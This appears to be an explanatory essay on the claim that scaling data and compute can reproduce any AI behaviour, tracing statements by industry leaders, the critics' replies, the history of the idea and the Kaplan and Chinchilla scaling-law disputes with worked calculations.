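# The claim that enough data and compute can reproduce any behaviour, and the charge that it is a dogma

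## What industry leaders have claimed about scale

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means building larger neural networks and training them on more data, using more computation (compute). It has been the central strategy of the leading AI companies since about 2020. Leaders of those companies have defended it with claims ranging from a forecast that a trend would continue to an announcement that the game was over. Critics describe their position as the belief that enough data and compute can reproduce any behaviour, and some call that belief a dogma. This description is stronger than most of what the leaders said.

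### How a network learns from examples

Programmers usually write rules for a computer to follow. Machine learning replaces those rules with examples. *What is deep learning*, in *Deep Learning with Python*, explains this contrast for beginners. The system that learns is most often a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters.

Suppose a taxi firm wants to tell customers how long a ride will last. Its data are records of the start, destination, hour, weather and duration of every past ride. An engineer feeds the details of one ride into the network, which at first returns a useless guess because its parameters start at random values. The loss measures how wrong the guess was. It could be, for instance, the square of the gap in minutes, so that a guess four minutes out gives a loss of 16 and a guess ten minutes out gives a loss of 100. A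 standard procedure then works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and goes on to the next rides. After millions of rounds the guesses are good. Compute is the total arithmetic this took, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

Among the firm's rides, short weekday trips across the centre are common, airport runs at four in the morning are rare, and rides in a blizzard hardly ever happen. The probabilities of all the different kinds of ride make up the distribution behind the records. A network generalises when it gives correct estimates for rides that were not in the records, which is easiest when those rides come from the same distribution. If the city closes its main bridge, tomorrow's rides will follow a different distribution, and this change is called a distribution shift.

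A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns in the same way from text. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is high when the model gives the true next token a low probability. The quantities are far larger than the taxi firm's. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, close to a million times as much data as a human learner receives.

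### What Altman and de Freitas said

On 23 September 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called *The Intelligence Age* on his personal website. He credited deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) with bringing humanity to the verge of its next leap in prosperity. He wrote that deep learning "worked, got predictably better with scale, and we dedicated increasing resources to it". Humanity, he said, had found an algorithm capable of learning "any distribution of data", and he added in parentheses that what it learns is in fact the "rules" behind the data. He claimed that, "to a shocking degree of precision", more compute and data made the algorithm better at helping people with hard problems. He wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away and that, although many details remained, "we will solve the remaining problems".

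For the taxi firm, learning the distribution would mean giving good estimates for rides as they usually occur, while learning the rules would mean learning what makes rides long or short, such as speed limits, traffic and rain. Altman moved from one to the other within a single sentence, and his readers have since confused separate claims too. VentureBeat, which printed the passage in full, introduced it as an argument that deep learning can generalise across a range of domains, but the passage does not quite argue that. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, accepted as "objectively true" that deep learning had improved predictably with scale, but rejected the claim about precision because comically wrong answers from the latest models were circulating on social media. On the plainest reading of his sentence, though, Altman meant that the trend was precise. A forecaster can predict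 the average error of next year's model to a decimal place even if that model still makes silly mistakes.

Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* reported that OpenAI was then raising around $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, and noted that this gave Altman an incentive to describe his product as phenomenally valuable. The Algorithmic Bridge doubted that fundraising was the motive, since OpenAI seemed to have more willing investors than it needed. Neither view is evidence for or against the sentence about distributions.

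Altman's next statement put something like a formula to the idea. In a post of 9 February 2025, Altman (2025), in *Three Observations*, wrote that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he meant chiefly training compute, data and inference compute, which is the calculation a model uses when it answers. In symbols, with I for intelligence and R for resources,

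I ≈ a · log R + b,

where a and b are constants. Equal steps in intelligence then require equal multiples of resources. If going from $1 million to $10 million buys one step, the next step costs another $90 million and the one after that another $900 million. Altman added that one can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". The gains are continuous, certainly, but on his own formula each dollar buys less than the one before it. What rescues the investment is a separate observation in the same post, that the economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". The cost of reaching a given I grows exponentially with I, so spending more makes sense only if the value grows faster still. That is a claim about economics, and a network could obey the logarithm perfectly while the claim about value was false.

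Another problem with the formula is that its left-hand side, intelligence, has no agreed unit. Scaling laws are curves that relate a model's size, data and compute to a measured quantity. Researchers have fitted them mainly to loss, and Altman moved from loss to intelligence without comment. He was more guarded about the practical gains. The software agent he imagined could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks up to a couple of days long, but it would lack "the biggest new ideas", need a lot of human supervision, and be "surprisingly bad" at some things.

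By June of that year, Altman sounded surer. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that the insights behind systems such as GPT-4 and o3 "will take us very far" and that the least likely part of the work was over. At the student hackathon TreeHacks in 2026, he said GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was the first model to make clear that the scaling hypothesis was fundamentally correct, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks*.

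Altman defended the position against its opponents in another appearance at Stanford, covered in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He said that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided to me", and that a generation of researchers had held the field back because they were overconfident about what scaling could not do. As evidence he cited an OpenAI model that had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture on which able people had long been stuck. He also conceded that language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that require a lot of judgement. This is consistent with his bet, since models can keep improving even if they are still worse than people at some tasks.

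The boldest of these statements is also the oldest, and it came from Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single system that could perform hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry. A columnist at The Next Web was unimpressed and compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games. De Freitas replied on Twitter on 14 May: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He wrote that solving the challenges of scale "is what will deliver AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Altman calls that term weakly defined and uses it for a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields.

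De Freitas's thread is remembered mainly for its exclamations, but it also listed what scale still required: models that were bigger, safer, more efficient in compute and faster at producing output, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". He said that these problems needed research, and gave as an example a new network design for longer memory. His idea of scale therefore included much of what other people would call invention. He thought "philosophy about symbols" was unnecessary, since large networks had no trouble creating and manipulating symbols.

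### Where "any behaviour" comes from

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has been the most persistent critic of these claims. In his first reply he named de Freitas's view "Scaling-Uber-Alles", but immediately admitted, in a passage quoted by The Next Web, that the name was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that simply enlarging the models would not be enough. Later in 2022 Marcus restated the view as the hypothesis that AGI might arise from larger scale "without fundamental new innovation", and reported that it was now called scaling maximalism. In that version AI "just needs more data, more efficiencies, bigger servers", without the smarter memory and new kinds of input that de Freitas had listed.

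Other restatements also used "simply" or "just", which turn a claim that scale helps into a claim that nothing else is necessary. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, wrote that about half a trillion dollars of investment rested on the premise that AGI could be reached "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (the chips on which networks run). He quoted Stanford's natural language processing group, which attributed to OpenAI and Anthropic a strategy of "simply scaling up". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. Fortune (2025) found that most academics in the field shared his view.

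No leader of an AI company appears to have said that scale can reproduce "any behaviour" in those terms. The closest statement came from James Betker, an OpenAI engineer quoted by Willison (2024). Betker had trained many generative models and noticed that, with enough parameters and training time, nearly all those trained on the same dataset converged to the same point. He concluded that the dataset determines a model's behaviour, "nothing else", and that the design of the network and the settings of the training run hardly matter. It does not follow that someone could assemble a dataset to produce any given behaviour. A critic might even welcome Betker's remark, since it ties a model's behaviour closely to its training examples.

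Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made a similar claim about nature. In his Nobel lecture of December 2024, he conjectured that a classical learning algorithm, one that runs on an ordinary computer, can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature" (Hassabis, 2024). In a conversation with James Manyika, he reasoned that most things in nature, such as the behaviour of a cell or the shape of a mountain, have a stable structure that survived over time, and so presumably have a pattern for a network to find. There he also weakened "any pattern" to "maybe in the limit most natural systems" (Manyika and Hassabis). Hassabis was talking about proteins and planets, though one could stretch the conjecture to cover everything people do, since they are part of nature too.

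Altman's claim about learning "any distribution of data" is weaker than the claim that a system can reproduce any behaviour. Somebody must first have recorded the behaviour. The taxi firm has recorded how long a million rides took, but not what its drivers do with their hands and feet when a child runs into the road. The system must also work in conditions similar to those in which the data was recorded. And somebody must be able to collect enough examples, but Altman's remark about what an algorithm "could" learn leaves open whether that is possible.

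The critics' version of the claim has some basis in Altman's own words, because his parenthetical remark about rules implies much of it. A network that had learned the rules behind everything people write and do would not need a record of each case, because it could work out the right behaviour in cases that nobody had recorded.

### Five claims under one heading

The quarrel over scale is easier to follow once the claims inside it have separate names.

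1. The fitting claim: for any fixed task, a large enough network with enough examples will match the behaviour in the examples.
2. The prediction claim: performance improves with scale along a curve that people can forecast.
3. The rules claim: networks trained at scale learn the rules that produce the data, and not only its surface patterns.
4. The generality claim: competence gained this way extends to tasks and conditions absent from the training data.
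5. The sufficiency claim: scaling present methods is enough for general intelligence, with no further basic discovery.

Altman's "any distribution of data" is the broadest form of the fitting claim, and Betker's remark is a practitioner's version of it. The fitting claim could be true even if the prediction claim were false. With enough records, the taxi network might match the rides as closely as anyone likes, but its error might fall so irregularly that the firm could never predict whether the next million records would help. Altman has asserted the prediction claim too, and more consistently than any other claim, since it appears in both the 2024 essay and *Three Observations*.

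If the error does fall by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in records, the network could achieve this by storing an increasingly detailed table of routes, hours and durations, with nothing inside it that corresponds to traffic. The prediction claim would then be true, but the rules claim would be false. Altman asserted the rules claim in his parenthetical remark, and de Freitas made a similar claim when he wrote that big networks create and manipulate symbols without difficulty. Neither offered evidence for it there, and falling error alone does not establish it.

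Even if the network has learned the true rules of how traffic builds up on this city's streets, those rules may be wrong for a city of trams and one-way systems. The rules claim can therefore hold where the generality claim fails. The leaders' statements vary most on generality. Altman's remark at Stanford that language models are "capable of figuring out new knowledge" tends to support the generality claim, but his admission about long tasks tends to count against it. According to Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scale, said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

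Finally, generality could be true and sufficiency false if a system performed well on many unfamiliar tasks but lacked something that general intelligence requires, such as planning over months, and no increase in size would provide it. Hassabis, who made the most ambitious conjecture about what networks can learn, holds roughly this view of today's language models. In an interview with Patel he called ever more accurate predictive models "clearly a necessary, but probably insufficient component" of AGI, and said that DeepMind was adding planning methods of the sort used in AlphaZero, its game-playing program. At Davos in January 2026 he described current systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

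De Freitas came closest to claiming that scale is enough, though his "scale" included new designs for memory. Altman's position is less clear. In early 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", a claim Marcus quoted and rejected. But building AGI that way could still require more than scale, and Altman has since said in a talk that he would bet there is another architecture yet to be discovered. Marcus took this as a retreat in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. To Marcus, this forecast seemed to rest on the same premise about scale, although the words he quotes from Musk don't mention a method.

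The critics' two main objections chiefly concern whether the claim holds for every behaviour and whether data and compute are enough. The first is about distribution shift. Marcus, who traces the point to his own work of 1998, holds that language models do well on items similar to their training data and struggle as the items become less similar. The second is that training data record the past, so a system that learns from them may have little relevant information when a problem is new and nobody has yet written down or demonstrated a solution. Some critics add that even familiar cases take too many examples. Patel gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting all sixteen or so years of the teenager's earlier physical experience as training data, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much for their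 self-driving cars.

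## How the belief in scale arose

The belief in scale began before large neural networks, among researchers who built ordinary language software. Around 2000, they found that extra text could help their programs more than better methods did. Over the next twenty years, others got similar results with images, speech and finally text of every kind, and made larger claims as their models grew.

### More text instead of better methods

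Banko and Brill, two researchers at Microsoft, wanted a better grammar checker. Before working on cleverer algorithms, they tried giving the existing ones far more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they tested four simple learning programs on words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Each program was given the words around a gap and had to choose which of the confusable words belonged there.

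Most researchers trained such programs on a million words or less. Banko and Brill used up to a billion, and accuracy kept rising by roughly the same amount each time the text grew tenfold. In choosing between "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2 per cent with a million words to 98.8 per cent with a billion, which removed about two thirds of the errors. For "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent, which removed just under half.

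The task suited the experiment unusually well because carefully edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to pay for labels. Banko and Brill also tried having the programs label new text themselves. When they kept all the machine-made labels, accuracy on "among" and "between" fell to 53 per cent at 500 million words, barely better than chance. Keeping only the labels on which ten classifiers agreed prevented this drop, but accuracy still peaked early and then slipped. More data kept helping only when the labels were right. An early reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that even a billion words of text did not give a stable estimate of how often some words occur.

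In 2009 the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira turned the observation into general advice. They wrote in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data invariably beat elaborate models with less. Their main examples were speech recognition and machine translation, where people produce the training data in their ordinary work. The translation systems of the time consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases, and engineers added a general rule only where it beat memorising, as it did for dates and numbers. The number of possible sentences is infinite, but people care about only a finite number of distinctions. The three argued that for many tasks a billion or so examples come close to covering everything that matters, "without generative rules".

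This supports the claim that enough data and compute can fit any behaviour, without requiring the claim that models learn the underlying rules. Altman's 2024 essay belongs to the same tradition, but its remark about learning the rules behind any distribution gives nearly the opposite explanation of why data works.

### What a brain can do in a tenth of a second

The next step came from neural networks, which had been out of favour. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained AlexNet, a network with about 60 million parameters, on about 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into a thousand categories. In that year's ImageNet competition, which allowed five guesses for each picture, AlexNet was wrong on 15.3 per cent of the pictures and the runner-up on 26.2 per cent. The result showed that a large network with enough labelled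 data could win at one hard task by a wide margin, but it did not isolate the effect of size, because AlexNet also used a different method from most of its rivals and very fast code for graphics chips.

Sutskever had expected something like this. In an interview with Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, he said that his work with Krizhevsky grew out of an argument about the speed of neurons, and that he had seen a version of it in a paper from the early 1980s. He used the argument in his talks and wrote it out in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* in January 2015.

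1. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so in 0.1 seconds it can fire only about ten times in a row.
2. People can recognise an object or a face in about 0.1 seconds, so the brain must do this in about ten successive steps, with a great many neurons working side by side at each step.
3. An artificial neuron can do about as much in one step as a real one. A large network with ten layers, each of which performs one step, could therefore do the same task if its connections had the right strengths.
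4. A large enough set of labelled examples contains the information needed to fix those strengths.
5. The standard training procedure will find them.

In a 2024 talk quoted by the investment firm Radical Ventures, Sutskever recalled concluding in 2014 that with a very big dataset and a very big network, "success is guaranteed". *Success is the only possible outcome* (Guerzhoy and Zhang, 2018), a set of course slides adapted from Sutskever's, makes explicit that the training set must be labelled and the budget for chips must be large enough.

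The comparison between real and artificial neurons is the easiest part of the argument to criticise. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, called this kind of theorising "incredibly simplistic and fanciful". Sutskever had conceded in 2015 that the claim was "not scientific fact", since real neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones. But the argument can still hold if the comparison is somewhat wrong. If one real neuron does as much as five artificial layers, engineers need fifty layers instead of ten, and networks did become much deeper.

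The point about labelled examples rests on a piece of mathematics. Leslie Valiant proved in 1984, roughly, that when a learner chooses among K possible functions, its error on new cases will be close to its error on the training cases once the number of training cases exceeds log K by a small constant factor. A network with N parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can take at most 2^(32N) different forms, and

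log₂ 2^(32N) = 32N.

A network with a million parameters needs about 32 million examples, a large but not absurd number. However, the result assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, so it doesn't guarantee that a network trained on daylight photographs will work at night.

The argument depends most on its last premise, that training will find the right connections. The points about neurons and tenths of a second show only that a good network exists. Sutskever acknowledged this in a 2015 podcast, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, where he said there were "no mathematical guarantees whatsoever" that training would succeed, and that its success was an empirical fact. His own essay describes a case where it failed. He tried to train networks to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and succeeded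 for strings of 25 and 29 digits but never for 31, though a suitable network for 31 digits certainly exists. His explanation was that training begins with the easy correlations in the data and works up to harder ones, and this problem has no easy ones. His word "guaranteed" therefore expressed a bet that the problems people care about are not like this one, which was a good bet for recognising objects and speech.

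The argument also doesn't cover tasks that take a person longer than a moment. A neuron can fire about 6,000 times in a minute of thought and some 260 million times in a month of work on a proof, so the ten-layer comparison does not apply. Sutskever did not claim that it did. *Deep Learning oral traditions*, Gradient Flow's report on talks by him and Google's Jeff Dean, limits the claim to perception tasks and to networks with enough training data. Still, in the podcast he described supervised learning as taking examples "of a certain behavior you want to imitate", and he found it "very hard to imagine what kind of things it cannot do". This is close to the view that critics now attribute to the whole industry.

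### Smooth curves and text without labels

AlexNet was a single success, so it gave little evidence of what the next tenfold increase in scale would bring. For *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu trained networks of many sizes on growing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four fields the error followed a power law, meaning that within each task, every tenfold increase in data removed the same fraction of the error. That fraction ranged from about 15 to about 55 per cent, depending on the task. Better network designs lowered the error but did not seem to make it fall any faster as data increased. These results were systematic evidence for the prediction claim, but only for error on test cases that resembled the training data.

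Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic, drew a bolder conclusion at about the same time in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it from memory in February 2026, in a conversation with Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. All the cleverness and new techniques "doesn't matter very much", he said, and only a few things do. He thought he had listed seven:

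- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data, which must cover a broad distribution
- the length of training
- an objective that "can scale to the moon", such as predicting text or reaching a goal for a reward
- two matters of normalisation and conditioning, which keep the arithmetic stable as the network grows

This list is longer than "data and compute", and some of the items require a good deal of invention, such as the methods that keep large networks stable and an objective that keeps producing improvement. The requirement that the data be broad matters most for the critics' case, because it is Amodei's answer to the worry about unfamiliar conditions. He recalled that GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the series, learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and that getting better at fiction did not make it much better at other text. Generalisation began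 to appear with GPT-2, which learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Given a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, the model would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the numbers, though not very well.

Amodei was less certain then than the title of his document suggests. He told Patel that when he first saw language models scale in 2019, he thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that scaling would lead where he hoped.

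The GPT models also solved a problem that had limited Sutskever's argument, the need for labels. Labels are expensive, and in January 2015 he had called learning without them "completely mysterious". A model that predicts the next word can train on any text without human labels, because the text itself supplies the answer, as it did in Banko and Brill's work on commonly confused words.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave this outlook its best-known slogan in March 2019 with a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that for seventy years AI researchers had kept building their own knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while, but that search and learning, general methods that can use more computation, had kept overtaking those programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

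Sutton's lesson compares two ways of doing research. He did not claim that the learning methods of 2019 were good enough, that performance would follow a predictable curve, or that imitating human text was the way to general intelligence. A reader could accept the whole essay and still think that the field needs a new learning algorithm. Sutton has since become a critic of language models, and Patel, who interviewed him, put it to Amodei that on such a view the companies are "scaling the wrong thing".

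GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was the largest test of the idea up to then. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, but much the same design. The loss continued to fall roughly as OpenAI had forecast. Given a few examples of a new task in its prompt, such as unscrambling anagrams or doing simple arithmetic, GPT-3 could often solve further cases without any change to its parameters, which GPT-2 had barely managed. Although the loss was predictable, the abilities that came with a given loss were not, and nobody had forecast in numbers when this one would appear.

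### From prediction to understanding

None of these results proves that a network learns the rules behind its data. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made the fullest case that it does. He had expected the curves to bend before models reached GPT-3's size, and he wrote the essay after they did not.

According to the strong version of the hypothesis, as he defined it, researchers who have a design that scales can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. According to the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one, and each part then scales. His argument for the strong version is about what a model must know to keep getting better at predicting text.

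Branwen measured a model's prediction loss in bits per character. If the model gave the true next character a probability p, the loss on that character is −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is one half and almost zero when p is close to one. The model's overall loss is the average over the whole text. Branwen described what a model has typically learned by the time its loss reaches each level.

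| Loss, in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: all possible characters are equally likely |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, with spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Text that sounds human for a few sentences |
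| About 0.7 | As much as a person who predicts the same text |

The later gains are tiny in bits but reflect a much better grasp of meaning, which Branwen summarised as "the last bits are deepest". One of his examples is a 73-character sentence about a woman called Janelle, who ate ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that cannot connect the name with the pronoun has to guess between "he" and "she" at even odds, which adds one bit to its prediction loss. Averaged over 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice a wrong pronoun at once. Remembering that a character died ten sentences ago, or that ice cream in a freezer does not melt, reduces the average loss even less. Branwen concluded that what separates a good model from a human predictor must be causality, common sense and reasoning about other people, since the model has already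 learned everything easier.

Branwen accepted that a model first memorises examples, as the translation systems of 2009 did. He guessed that a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take, so memorising is the simpler solution on a small dataset. But the list of memorised sums has to grow with the range of numbers. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000 and a hundred million below 10,000, while the procedure for carrying digits stays the same length. With enough varied data, he argued, the simplest model that predicts the sums correctly is arithmetic.

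The main objection, which Branwen raised himself, is that a model could make the last gains in prediction without understanding. It might spend its capacity "absorbing more and more literal data and facts" without ever learning to reason, or learning to reason might take more text than exists. Branwen called the argument for scale "logically impeccable", since a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but said he had never found it convincing. He doubted whether any real model would get that far, because some algorithms can solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe to do it.

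The objection is stronger because the loss is an average. Suppose a passage names an obscure village. A model that has never been trained on the name might give it a probability of 1 in 1,024, a loss of 10 bits, while a model that has memorised the passage would have almost no loss. Those 10 bits would offset the loss from guessing at random between two pronouns ten times. Networks can memorise far more names, dates and quotations than any person can, so a model could match the human average of 0.7 bits and still reason worse than people do. Branwen avoided this problem only by setting a stricter condition, that the model should predict as well as a person "for every string". If a model met that condition, it would be hard to deny that it understood what it read. But training lowers the average loss, and the curves that impressed him also measured the average.

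The small size of the last gains in prediction both supports Branwen's argument and weakens it. If a piece of reasoning saves only a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, training does little to reinforce it, and many larger savings are easier to learn first. Branwen thought that enough data and compute would overcome this, and he took GPT-3's ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples as a sign that this was already happening.

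## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

The prediction claim is the easiest of the five to test, because researchers have written the curve as an equation and trained hundreds of models to check it. The equation predicts loss well on text that resembles the training text, but it predicts the abilities people want from a model much less well.

### A hundred times the compute

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and recorded the loss each one reached. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they described the results with one formula:

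L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, the same kind of average that Branwen used. It is measured per token instead of per character and uses natural logarithms instead of bits, so the figures are on a different scale. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The team chose the other five values, all constants, to match the measured losses: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is that due to the limited amount of text. Both shrink as the model and its training text grow, but neither reaches zero.

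The team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model the formula gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, it gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

Training takes about 6ND floating-point operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times the compute, roughly 6 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 6 × 10²³. Its loss is about 6 per cent lower, which means that the smaller model typically assigns the true next token a probability of about 14 per cent and the larger one about 16 per cent.

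The return looks better if one leaves out E, the floor. E is the uncertainty in the next word that no amount of scale removes. After "the winning raffle ticket was number", for example, even someone who knew everything about English would have to guess. A hundred times the compute halves the rest of the loss, from 0.246 to 0.124.

The first scaling law for language models was a pure power law with no floor, so it implied that the loss would eventually fall to zero. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* points out that the paper that introduced the law already predicted that this could not go on indefinitely. In laws that include a floor, E is an estimate of what the loss would be if N and D were infinite, and nobody has measured it. Branwen argues that a model that reached the floor would have to understand a great deal, so E is not a ceiling on intelligence.

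A forecast is more convincing if someone makes it before the result is known, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of internal code from runs that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Hoffmann's formula did less well in a later test. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the DeepMind runs well when fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to the runs that used less compute and then used to predict the larger ones, the errors grew with the gap in compute.

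In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) defends the laws, arguing that they keep progress predictable despite diminishing returns. Lu says the laws measure "logical compute", an abstract amount of work, which is separate from the practical burden of doing it. If chips and software improve in the meantime, a hundred times the compute need not cost a hundred times as much money. This is a fair point about cost, but it doesn't change the shape of the curve.

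### Two recipes for the same budget

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the law without a floor in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020). They also studied how to divide a fixed compute budget, C, between a larger model and more text, and estimated that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated C^0.50. With a budget a thousand times as large, the model should be about 155 times as large by Kaplan's estimate, but about 32 times as large by Hoffmann's, with about 32 times as much text.

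OpenAI built GPT-3 on the first recipe, with fewer than two tokens of text per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher was similar, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter and took about as much compute to train as Gopher. Hoffmann's formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 and Chinchilla 1.94, and Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher. The better model's loss was lower by only about 0.06, which makes the 0.12 in the worked example look less trivial.

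Two leading laboratories may have disagreed because they counted parameters differently. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, which makes up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, simulated the Chinchilla study with Kaplan's way of counting and at Kaplan's small scale, and obtained an exponent close to his. Lilian Weng, a former head of safety research at OpenAI, discusses the dispute at length in her review of the field, *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), and describes scaling laws as a framework for dividing "precious compute" between N and D. According to DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of her review, she regards Kaplan's recipe as a local approximation. It was roughly right for small models, but a slight error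 in the exponent became a large one when people extended the line to models far bigger than any in the experiments.

A second team reran the experiments in 2024, changing one factor at a time. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), the team found that Kaplan's group had left the output layer out of its compute figures, given small models too long a warm-up at the start of training, and not tuned the training settings separately for each model size. With these problems corrected, Kaplan's setup gave almost exactly Hoffmann's recipe.

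Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the training schedule. Engineers usually shrink the changes to a model's parameters over a training run until they are close to zero at the end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for models of every size. In the summer of 2026 Diogo Almeida, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI when the first law appeared, revived this explanation in a post called "Scaling Laws, Honestly" and called the problem a bug. According to 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, he reasoned that progress levels off when the changes become tiny, so the models seemed to have learned all they could from more text when the schedule had only slowed them down. Kaplan's team had written that the results were "largely independent of learning rate schedule". Almeida thought this was technically true for a fixed amount of text, but wrong for the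 unlimited text that the law was supposed to describe.

新智元 turned this into a story of a trillion dollars' worth of wasted computing, but the post was milder. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* notes that Almeida admitted he had missed the problem himself and asked for a corrective note on the original paper. The evidence for his diagnosis is weaker than for the other two. The second team arrived at Hoffmann's recipe even when it kept the size of the changes constant throughout training, so a well-matched schedule cannot be essential to the result. The fixed schedule may still have harmed Kaplan's own runs, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives another explanation, that Kaplan's team extrapolated from the early part of training, before the models had converged.

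Hoffmann's formula needed a correction too. For Gopher's compute budget, it gave an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters, while the team's other two methods gave 60 to 70 billion. In 2024 Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed part of the data and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They found that the published version fitted the data poorly, and that its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped too early. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged the mistake, and the new fit agrees with their other two methods.

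The new fit puts the floor at about 1.82 instead of 1.69. In the worked example, the old fit predicts a loss of 1.81 for the model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and text, which the new fit rules out at any scale. For Chinchilla itself, the two predictions differ by only about 0.04.

The advice about text is just as sensitive. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best number of tokens per parameter from the formula:

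D/N = K · C^((α − β)/(α + β))

where K is a constant. If α and β are equal, the exponent is zero and a fixed ratio such as 20 is right for every budget. With the values of 0.34 and 0.28 that Hoffmann's team published, the exponent is about 0.1, and the best ratio roughly doubles for every thousandfold increase in compute. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many left out details that other researchers would need to repeat the fit, although any of these choices can change the law that comes out.

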